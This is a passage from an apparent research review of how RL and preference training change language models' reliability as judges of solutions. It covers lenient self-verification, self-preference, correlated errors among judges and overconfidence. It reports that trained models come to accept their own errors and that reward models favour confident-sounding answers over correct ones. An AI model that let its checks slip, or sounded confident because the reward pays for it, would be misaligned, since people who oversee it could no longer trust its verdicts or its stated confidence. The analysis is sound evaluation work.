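| RL on science | 63.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| RL on instruction following | 67.3 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| RL on agent tasks | 62.0 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Mixed RL | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Distilled from the five RL models | 73.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

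Models got better at judging solutions from the final answer after every RL run, but their scores for judging from the reasoning fell by 25 points after mixed RL. Across the models, solving ability correlated positively with judging from the answer (0.63) and negatively with judging from the reasoning (−0.53). *To Mix or To Merge* interprets this to mean that models naturally develop an intuition for right answers as they get better at solving problems, while their rigour in checking reasoning can deteriorate.

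The rise in the judging score from 71.8 for the SFT model to 73.9 for the mixed-RL model may not reflect better judging. Each model judged its own work, so the share of correct solutions rose with its solving ability. If the judge scores are plain accuracy, a judge that accepted every solution would score exactly the figure in the "problems solved" column. That baseline rose by 14 points between the two models. When judging from the final answer, the SFT model beat it by 13.3 points and the mixed-RL model by only 1.0. Of the single-domain models, only the one trained on agent tasks increased its lead over the baseline.

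The type of solution also changes. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as verifiers, found that weak solvers' errors are easier to detect than strong solvers' errors. So a model's score could fall because its judgement got worse or because its mistakes became more convincing.

But neither effect can fully explain the fall to 58.1. The distilled model solved almost the same share of problems as the mixed-RL model, yet scored 81.0 when judging from the reasoning. The difference must come from something about mixed RL or the outputs it led to. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that training signals from different domains interfered with one another and pushed the model towards judging by superficial patterns in the text, though it found little interference in solving. Longer training is another possible cause, since the mixed run lasted 1,000 steps, against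 400 for each single-domain run.

The collapse was worst on IFEval, where the mixed-RL model followed the instructions 93.5% of the time but only 27.5% of its judgments of its own reasoning were right. Accepting bad responses could account for at most 6.5 points of its 72.5% error rate, because only 6.5% of its responses were bad. The remaining 66 points or more must come from rejecting good ones, so the model rejected at least 70% of its good responses.

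This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a judge will accept incorrect outputs. It also conflicts with the study's explanation for low IFEval scores, that the judge approves a sensible plan in the reasoning and misses that the output broke the rules. That explanation may hold for other models in the study, but it can't account for most of the mixed-RL model's errors.

The prompt may have contributed. It told the model to judge strictly, to avoid solving the problem, and to answer "insufficient" when in doubt. The scoring also counted a missing verdict as "insufficient". A model that became more cautious, or worse at writing its verdict in the required format, would therefore look as if it had lost its ability to judge. Forbidding the judge to solve the problem also removes one of the main ways better solving could help it. Letting the judge work out its own answer might give a different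 result.

The gain from RL on agent tasks is easier to trust. The model trained this way solved only slightly more problems than the SFT model, so the mix of correct and wrong solutions changed little. Its judging from the reasoning improved on all four benchmarks, rising from 72.3 to 88.5 on IFEval. The researchers think this is because using tools over many turns forces a model to keep checking intermediate results. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare agent training with and without feedback from tools.

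The other single-domain runs were less encouraging. Within the domain a model had trained on, judging from the reasoning sometimes improved (by 5.1 points for science) and sometimes got worse (by 10.7 for instruction following). Outside that domain, 11 of the 12 scores fell. The maths model had the largest drop, from 73.4 to 56.2 on science questions. This looks somewhat like forgetting, but the agent-trained model is a strong counterexample because none of the four benchmarks tested its own domain.

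The two correlations add little to these comparisons. They appear to rest on nine closely related models, the eight in the table and one made by merging weights. With nine data points, a correlation must reach about 0.67 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither does. The negative correlation also depends heavily on the mixed-RL model. Recalculating it from the published averages without that model gives about −0.35.

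### Do trained solvers accept too much?

Many models are poor at rejecting wrong solutions, whatever their training. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, found that models often check solutions less accurately than they solve problems, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step tasks. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and tended to miss small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Giving them an explicit rubric improved their accuracy.

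The finding is surprising because a verdict with only two options is easier to guess than the answer to most problems. It contradicts the common assumption that checking is easier than solving. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this assumption now fails for coding agents too, since they can produce complex solutions more easily than anyone can reliably verify them. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that when fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, the model learns to recognise a correct statement before it can produce one. The two results are compatible because recognising a fact the model has seen many times is much simpler than finding one flawed step in a long argument.

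But a gap between solving and verifying doesn't show that RL made verifying worse. A gap would also appear if RL improved a model's solving and left its verifying as bad as before. *Variation in Verification* found that better solvers generally make better verifiers, but it compared different models, which differ in much more than the amount of RL training.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, offer a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 maths problems with either SFT or RL, and tested how well each model scored its own solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of those self-assessments, with solving accuracy in brackets:

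| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.2% (1.1%) | 25.3% (14.1%) | 50.5% (17.5%) |
| SFT | 11.7% (3.6%) | 13.1% (5.2%) | 40.0% (11.3%) |
| RL on solving | 26.8% (24.0%) | 35.8% (32.5%) | 46.6% (41.7%) |

RL on solving produced better judges than SFT did at every size. This is weak evidence for RL, because SFT also made the 3B and 7B models worse at solving, which suggests that this SFT was a poor baseline. Compared with the base model, RL on solving improved judging at two sizes and worsened it at 7B. At every size, the RL-trained model's accuracy as a judge was within 5 points of its accuracy as a solver, as we would expect from a model that accepted nearly everything it wrote. Adding a direct reward for correct verdicts raised average judging accuracy to between 69% and 75%.

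The AIME 2024 results are stronger evidence that the 7B model's judging changed. Before RL, it solved 2.1% of the problems and correctly judged 45.9% of its attempts. Even if it recognised every correct attempt, it must have correctly judged at least 44% of the wrong ones. After RL, it solved 12.1% and correctly judged 21.7%, so it correctly judged at most 25% of the wrong ones. The change in the share of correct solutions can't explain that drop.

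The result could still arise because RL makes failures harder to detect, without making models worse at checking. Liu and colleagues asked each model to predict the exact score from an automatic checker, which gave 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required box, and −1 for an answer with no box. If a base model often omits the box, many of its failures are easy to spot. Once RL trains it to use the box, the remaining failures are wrong answers that take some mathematics to detect.

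*From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-3B to solve maths problems with GRPO raised its accuracy at verifying its own solutions from 16.2% to 32.9%. Part of this gain probably comes from learning to follow the instructions. Each verdict was a simple pass or fail, and the base model solved 28.1% of the problems, so it would have scored 28.1% by passing every solution and 71.9% by failing every one. Its score of 16.2% suggests that it often gave no usable verdict. Even after RL, the model scored less than it would have by passing everything (38.4%) or failing everything (61.6%).

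The clearest evidence of why RL might make a judge more lenient comes from a study of much smaller models. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. SFT first taught each model to propose a step and then label it correct or wrong. If the label was "wrong", the model tried the step again. GRPO then rewarded only the final answer, so the labels affected the reward indirectly, by determining which steps the model kept.

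After GRPO, many of the models made fewer false rejections and more false acceptances. On the harder multiplication problems, for example, the 16-million-parameter model's rate of rejecting correct steps fell from about 14% to about 1%, while its rate of accepting wrong steps rose from about 1% to 9%. Yu and colleagues call this an optimistic bias. RL had mostly exchanged false rejections for false acceptances, without making the model better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

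RL training gives the model an incentive to be lenient when it checks steps. Every time the model rejects a correct step, it has to redo the work, and training limits the number of steps per problem. Accepting wrong steps also hurts performance, but less so if most proposed steps are correct. As RL makes the solver more accurate, wrong steps become rarer and the incentive to be lenient grows. A small change to the model's output layer can also make it more lenient, whereas learning to detect errors is much harder.

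This leniency did not appear on some easier problems, where both error rates fell. The researchers ran each configuration only once because repeating dozens of training runs would have cost too much. They also caution that the results may not carry over to large language models, which can reason about a doubtful step in words. The mechanism applies most naturally to models that check their work while solving. It gives less reason to expect leniency towards a finished solution written by someone else, because rejecting it creates no extra work for the judge.

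To test the incentive directly, Yu and colleagues trained a 4-million-parameter model that could choose whether to check each multiplication step, and replaced its labels with accurate ones to which they added errors at a fixed rate. In both versions of the experiment, the labels accepted 10% of wrong steps. The model was checking about 60% of its steps by the end of training when the labels also rejected 10% of correct steps, but it stopped checking altogether when they rejected 40%.

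## Does it matter whose output is judged?

It matters because models tend to miss more errors in their own solutions than in those of unrelated models. In the largest comparison so far, post-training made models more useful for checking other families' solutions but also made them accept more of their own mistakes. The evidence that RL caused these changes is much weaker, partly because many of the models learned by imitating an RL-trained model and had no RL themselves.

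### Thirty-seven models checking one another

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks covered maths, science, social science and common sense, plus three kinds of program-generated problem (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and a logic puzzle called 3SAT). Each verifier was prompted to act as a teacher marking a student's work. It saw the question and the answer, but not a reference solution or who had written the answer, and it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

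The researchers sorted the pairings into three settings. In self-verification, a model judges its own solutions. In intra-family verification, it judges solutions from other models in its family, and in cross-family verification, solutions from models in other families. They counted base and post-trained models as separate families, so Qwen3 judging Qwen3-Base is cross-family.

Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain was largest when models judged answers from other families and smallest when they judged their own. Better solvers benefited no more than weaker ones from judging their own answers.

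Lu and colleagues then compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions. After post-training, both families rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. The Qwen3 models also became less useful for checking other members of their family. Both families improved substantially at verifying solutions from other families, and Qwen3 improved the most.

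One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a separate check adds little. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search is crude, because it counts a stray "wait" the same as a full recalculation, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Self-checking can't explain why Qwen2.5 accepted more of its own errors after post-training, since it rarely checks its work.

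### Was RL the cause?

Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to GRPO, because both Qwen families used it. But the families' training involved more than GRPO. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5 was trained with SFT on millions of examples, followed by two further stages. *Large Language Models* (2025), a physics paper that uses Qwen2.5, identifies these as DPO and then GRPO with a reward model. The reward model scored qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness, so the GRPO stage was closer to RLHF than to RLVR.

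The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba put only its flagship models through the full training sequence and trained the smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns to match a larger model's output probabilities. All five Qwen3 models that Lu and colleagues could pair with a base version, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were distilled. The 32-billion-parameter model did go through RL, but the study had no base version of it. So the Qwen3 comparison mostly shows the effect of training a small model to imitate an RL-trained one.

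The same is true of the "DeepSeek" models, which are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its RL-trained model R1. They check themselves often, which shows that a model can learn self-checking through SFT. Qwen2.5 did go through GRPO but rarely checks itself, so GRPO alone doesn't produce self-checking.

Gain also fell partly because the models got better at solving the problems themselves, which left less room for gain. Post-training raised Qwen3's solving accuracy by an average of 35.4 points and Qwen2.5's by 8.2.

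The rise in the false positive rate needs a different explanation, probably that the remaining errors were harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't simply reflect the stronger solver failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to carry the mistake through consistently.

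Self-checking makes this selection effect stronger. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes and its check catches 24 of them. The check misses the other 16, a false positive rate of 40%. If the model runs the same check while solving and corrects every mistake it catches, only those 16 remain. Repeating the check would miss all of them, a false positive rate of 100%, although the model's ability to spot errors hasn't changed. A real model's checks vary between attempts, so a second check would catch something, but probably less than the first.

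Lu and colleagues' cross-family results come close to the cleanest test, in which both versions of a model judge the same solutions. The base and post-trained versions of a Qwen3 model had 26 solvers in common, but the base version also judged the six post-trained Qwen3 models, while the post-trained version judged the five weaker base ones. If the 35.4-point difference in accuracy applies to these models, the post-trained version's solvers were about 6 points less accurate on average, which left more room for gain and more errors that were easy to spot. This probably exaggerates the benefit of post-training, but the difference seems too small to account for all of it.

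The fair test of self-verification would have Qwen3-Base judge the same solutions that Qwen3 wrote and judged. If Qwen3-Base accepted just as many of the wrong solutions, post-training would have changed the errors in them, not how well the model judges. Lu and colleagues' data include these pairings, but the published averages combine them with others.

Strong models can still find some of their own errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems and then checked each step. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which it could not have done by accepting every step.

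### Do models favour their own text?

A model might accept its own errors more readily than another model's for two main reasons. It may favour text that resembles its own, or it may make the same mistake again when it checks. Rewriting a solution in another style could help with the favouritism but wouldn't stop the model from repeating the mistake.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models react differently to their own text. They measured entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Low entropy means the model is confident about what comes next. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, then each read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the effect can't be due to one model's writing being easier for all of them to predict.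 The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference for the chat version's text.

The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily with size, reaching 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and a fair coin flip has 0.69 nats.) Asvin G. and Lindsey compared checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, to see when the effect appears in training. The base model showed no effect. After SFT, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting. RLVR then increased the effect modestly, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

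So RL strengthened a reaction that earlier training had already produced. The reaction grew most for text in the user's message, which could matter for judging because a judge usually reads solutions there. But Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test whether lower entropy makes a judge more lenient. Each checkpoint also read its own answers, so the text changed at each stage. If RLVR made the model's writing more predictable to any reader, the measured effect would grow even if the model got no better at recognising its own text.

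The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal representation of how unexpected the latest token was. Pushing this representation towards high surprise raised the model's entropy. A model's own text contains few surprises, so the model could react to that text without identifying the author. Llama relied on a different mechanism when the researchers asked it directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

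Research on self-preference, the tendency of judges to favour their own outputs, had already raised the question of whether it matters whose output is judged. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. But according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reviews this research, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

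A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. When exactly one of two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to favour their own answers more. Letting judges reason before choosing made them favour their own wrong answers less, especially in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

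The 86% figure overstates favouritism because it covers only questions that the judge had answered wrongly, and on those it might choose any plausible wrong answer, even one it didn't write. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, only about 10% of the self-preference remained.

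What remained was larger in bigger models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right:

| Size of judge | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
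| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |

The increase with size matches the entropy results, so larger models may favour text they find familiar. Larger models may also write more persuasive wrong answers than the models that supplied the replacements. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues found similar, though noisier, results when they used only replacements from models of similar accuracy. They didn't compare base models with RL-trained ones, so the table can't show whether RL contributes.

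Self-preference also varies a lot between models and tasks. With the control in place, Llama 3.3 70B showed no self-preference on maths. On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference for a judge's own model, and cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the alternatives.

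Self-preference was much more consistent in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where eight models ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. A judge could do this without recognising its own writing, because a model with unusual ideas about what makes a good medical answer would apply them both when writing answers and when ranking them.

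### Similar models make similar mistakes

If most apparent self-preference comes from questions that the judge can't answer, using a different model as the judge helps only if that model can answer them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the score

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

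where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Models similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks.

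Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern by comparing the text of the models' solutions. The more closely a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted, and the lower the verifier gain was across families. Strong models may write similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to spot, which could produce the same pattern without any bias. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

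*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge can accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the solver. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that matches its own, and is wrong on half the questions the solver gets wrong. It would accept 30% of the solver's wrong answers, compared with 17% if the two models chose their wrong answers independently. If the judge were grading its own answers and always answered a given question the same way, it would accept all its mistakes.

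Choosing a judge from another company reduces shared errors only slightly. In the same data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 points more often than two models from different companies, other things being equal. Agreement rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models improve, especially among instruction-tuned models. RL might therefore make good judges less independent of good solvers by improving both, but neither study compared models before and after RL.

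Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of judge, built to choose among fixed options, shared many errors with language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that if judges share a mistake and apply it consistently, checks based on agreement have no contradiction to detect.

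### Choosing a judge

A strong model from a different family than the solver is a sensible default judge, and the solver itself is a poor choice for the final check. But models from different families can still make the same mistakes. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for instance, may share habits with both families. Developers should measure the judge's false positive rate on solutions from the solver they plan to use. A hundred solutions known to be wrong are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend using correct answers to calibrate each pairing of judge and model.

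What the judge has to check also matters. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on maths and logic problems, where a verifier can often test a solution by working through it. Gains were smaller on factual questions, where a verifier that lacks the relevant fact has little basis for judging the answer.

Using a stronger judge doesn't always help either. *Variation in Verification* found that GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for checking the strongest solvers' work. Both raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 points. A good verifier helped more with weaker solvers. On fairly easy maths problems, GPT-4o's checks narrowed the gap between Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For a strong solver, a reference solution or an automatic test is likely to help more than another language model, because it doesn't depend on the judge spotting the error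 unaided.

Developers who use RL to improve a solver need to keep testing its judge on labelled solutions from the latest checkpoint, because the judge's false positive rate may be far higher after training than before.

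## Does training on human preferences make a model overconfident?

Models trained on human preferences are usually more overconfident than the base models they came from, but it is unclear how much of the increase is due to RL. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished chat model, which has also gone through SFT. The few experiments that measure the RL stage separately mostly find that it adds little overconfidence.

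A model's confidence can mean either the output probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence it states when asked, such as "90%" or "very high". A developer could use either as a judge's score, and training can distort one without distorting the other.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers on some of MMLU's four-option questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error (ECE), rose from 0.007 before post-training, which is close to perfect, to 0.074 afterwards, about ten times as high.

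This average covers all four options, so it understates the error in the probability of the model's preferred answer. If post-training moved probability from the other three options to the preferred one, the preferred answer's probability was too high by roughly twice the average, or about 15 points.

The base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model hadn't become worse at choosing answers. The second chart is labeled "ppo", but OpenAI gave no details of its training method, so the charts show the combined effect of all the training after pre-training.

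A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had seen the same problem at Anthropic, which they reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. An RLHF model they trained from these base models looked very badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

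Temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. For a yes-or-no verdict, this divides the log-odds by the same number. A temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, and leaves 50% unchanged. One temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities fairly evenly.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier RL might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix. Later work found that the distortion varies. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They reported calibration 10–50% better than earlier calibration methods on three benchmarks.

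Raising the temperature doesn't fix overconfident wording either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models at the highest available temperature still used phrases that strengthen a claim more often than phrases that hedge it.

### Rewards for sounding confident

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that if the reward model used in RLHF gives higher scores to answers that sound confident, the model in training will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

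To test this, they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is better than the other. They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer. The main comparison used two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low one.

Both models in the main test, a conventional reward model and a DPO model used as one, consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence. This preference is reasonable for a good answer, but the models showed it for the worse answer in each pair too. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

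A reward model from the OpenAssistant project showed a slightly different bias, penalising hedging heavily but not rewarding extra emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that it scored plain statements at 4.03, statements with a strengthening phrase at 0.82 and hedged statements at −1.86. Either bias would discourage a model from admitting doubt.

Leng and colleagues then tried two repairs. In the first, PPO-M, they fine-tuned the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. It learned to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

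adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose r̄ is 1. A reward of 3 becomes 5 if the model states full confidence and 1 if it states none. A reward of −1 becomes −3 with full confidence and 1 with none.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first. All the PPO runs started from the same SFT checkpoint. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

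| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average stated confidence (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| PPO with prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |

The best evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from comparing the third row with PPO-M. Both runs used prompts that asked for confidence, but the third row used the original reward model and PPO-M used the corrected one. With the original reward model, stated confidence rose to nearly 100% and became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When Llama answered directly, ECE was higher with the original reward model than with the corrected one on all six test sets.

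Ordinary PPO, however, did little harm. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration compared with SFT, but it lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama, and most of the changes were tiny for a second model, Mistral-7B. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's ECE fell because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while its average stated confidence probably stayed at about 98–99%. Most of the overconfidence was already present before RLHF.

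In the table, AUROC never reaches 0.6, and neither repair raised it above the SFT model's, so both worked mainly by lowering stated confidence overall. PPO-C doesn't reward honest probabilities because its adjustment is linear in s. A model does best by stating full confidence if it expects its answer to score even slightly above average, and zero confidence if it expects to score slightly below. A Brier reward avoids this problem. Both repairs also rely on the reward model's preferences rather than on which answers are correct.

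None of this explains GPT-4's charts, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to answer options rather than the confidence it states. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that "preference collapse" distorts those probabilities. On this account, preference training teaches a model to concentrate on the favoured response and neglect the alternatives, and the model does the same on questions where the alternatives deserve some probability.

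### SFT or RL?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured calibration at each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the stage that made it worse. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on example instructions and responses. At each stage, they tested it on predicting the next word of ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia, and answering MMLU questions.

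SFT generally raised ECE, and more passes through the data usually raised it further. ECE rose most with Alpaca, a set of responses generated by an OpenAI model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the volunteers' data was more varied. They then trained the model fine-tuned on Alpaca with PPO for three more passes, and its calibration got no worse.

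This experiment can't show that RLHF is harmless, because SFT and PPO used different training methods. The researchers ran PPO with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. When they tried LoRA for SFT, it prevented most of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning caused, so PPO might have looked harmless because LoRA limited how much PPO could change the model. In addition, the reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings rather than people's.

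SFT can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the data. It greatly improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B, where the training data came from the same seven tasks as the tests. Training on Alpaca can harm calibration because the dataset gives one sample response to each instruction, and repeated passes teach a model to put nearly all its probability on that response.

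In the same Qwen3 experiment, DPO lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.117, but it also lowered average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785. The loss was much larger when the model assessed its own answers to GSM8K problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. If a judge lost AUROC in the same way, rescaling its confidence scores couldn't restore it. This result comes from only one training run, though, and there was no similar drop in the other self-assessment tests.

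The most recent broad comparison comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open models before and after instruction tuning, their term for all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks each part of the text as coming from the user or the assistant. These are the ECE scores on MMLU:

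| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points, and the chat format brought the total increase to 15.8. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points from tuning and another 1.1 from the chat format. In all three families, ECE rose more for the smaller model than for the larger one. For Gemma 3 4B, ECE in the chat format is about the same as the share of questions it got wrong (42%), as would happen if the model assigned a probability close to 100% to nearly every answer it picked.

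Although the paper describes the scores as covering all four options, that match also suggests that they cover only the answer the model picked. If so, the right comparison is with the estimate of about 15 points for GPT-4's preferred answer, which is very close to the average increase here.

The comparison still doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of RL. Qwen3 4B, for example, was trained to imitate a larger model and had no RL itself, yet its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Imitating a sharpened model can apparently pass on the overconfidence, so a finished model's calibration is weak evidence of whether that model was trained with RL.

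Two explanations could reconcile these results. SFT may cause most of the damage, in which case RLHF matters less than people think. Or the RLHF in the smaller experiments may have been too mild to have the effect it has in commercial models. Leng and colleagues used only 20,480 prompts, and Zhu and colleagues used LoRA. Running the same calibration test on each of Lambert and colleagues' *Tülu 3* checkpoints could help settle this. It would separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR, but it wouldn't cover RLHF with a learned reward model.

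### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a tuned model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own, which they call ownership bias. For each MMLU question, they showed the model the four options one at a time as proposed answers, once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already given that answer, and once in the user's message.

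They measured confidence in three ways. P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, asks whether the proposed answer is true and takes the probability of "true" as the score. The other two ask the model for a percentage or for a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The table gives the average increase when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Method | Increase in confidence, in points | Increase in ECE, in points |
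|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Confidence rose for all six models with all three methods, but by very different amounts. When models were asked for a percentage, confidence in their "own" answers rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 8 to 22 points depending on the method. The pattern also appeared on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without listed options.

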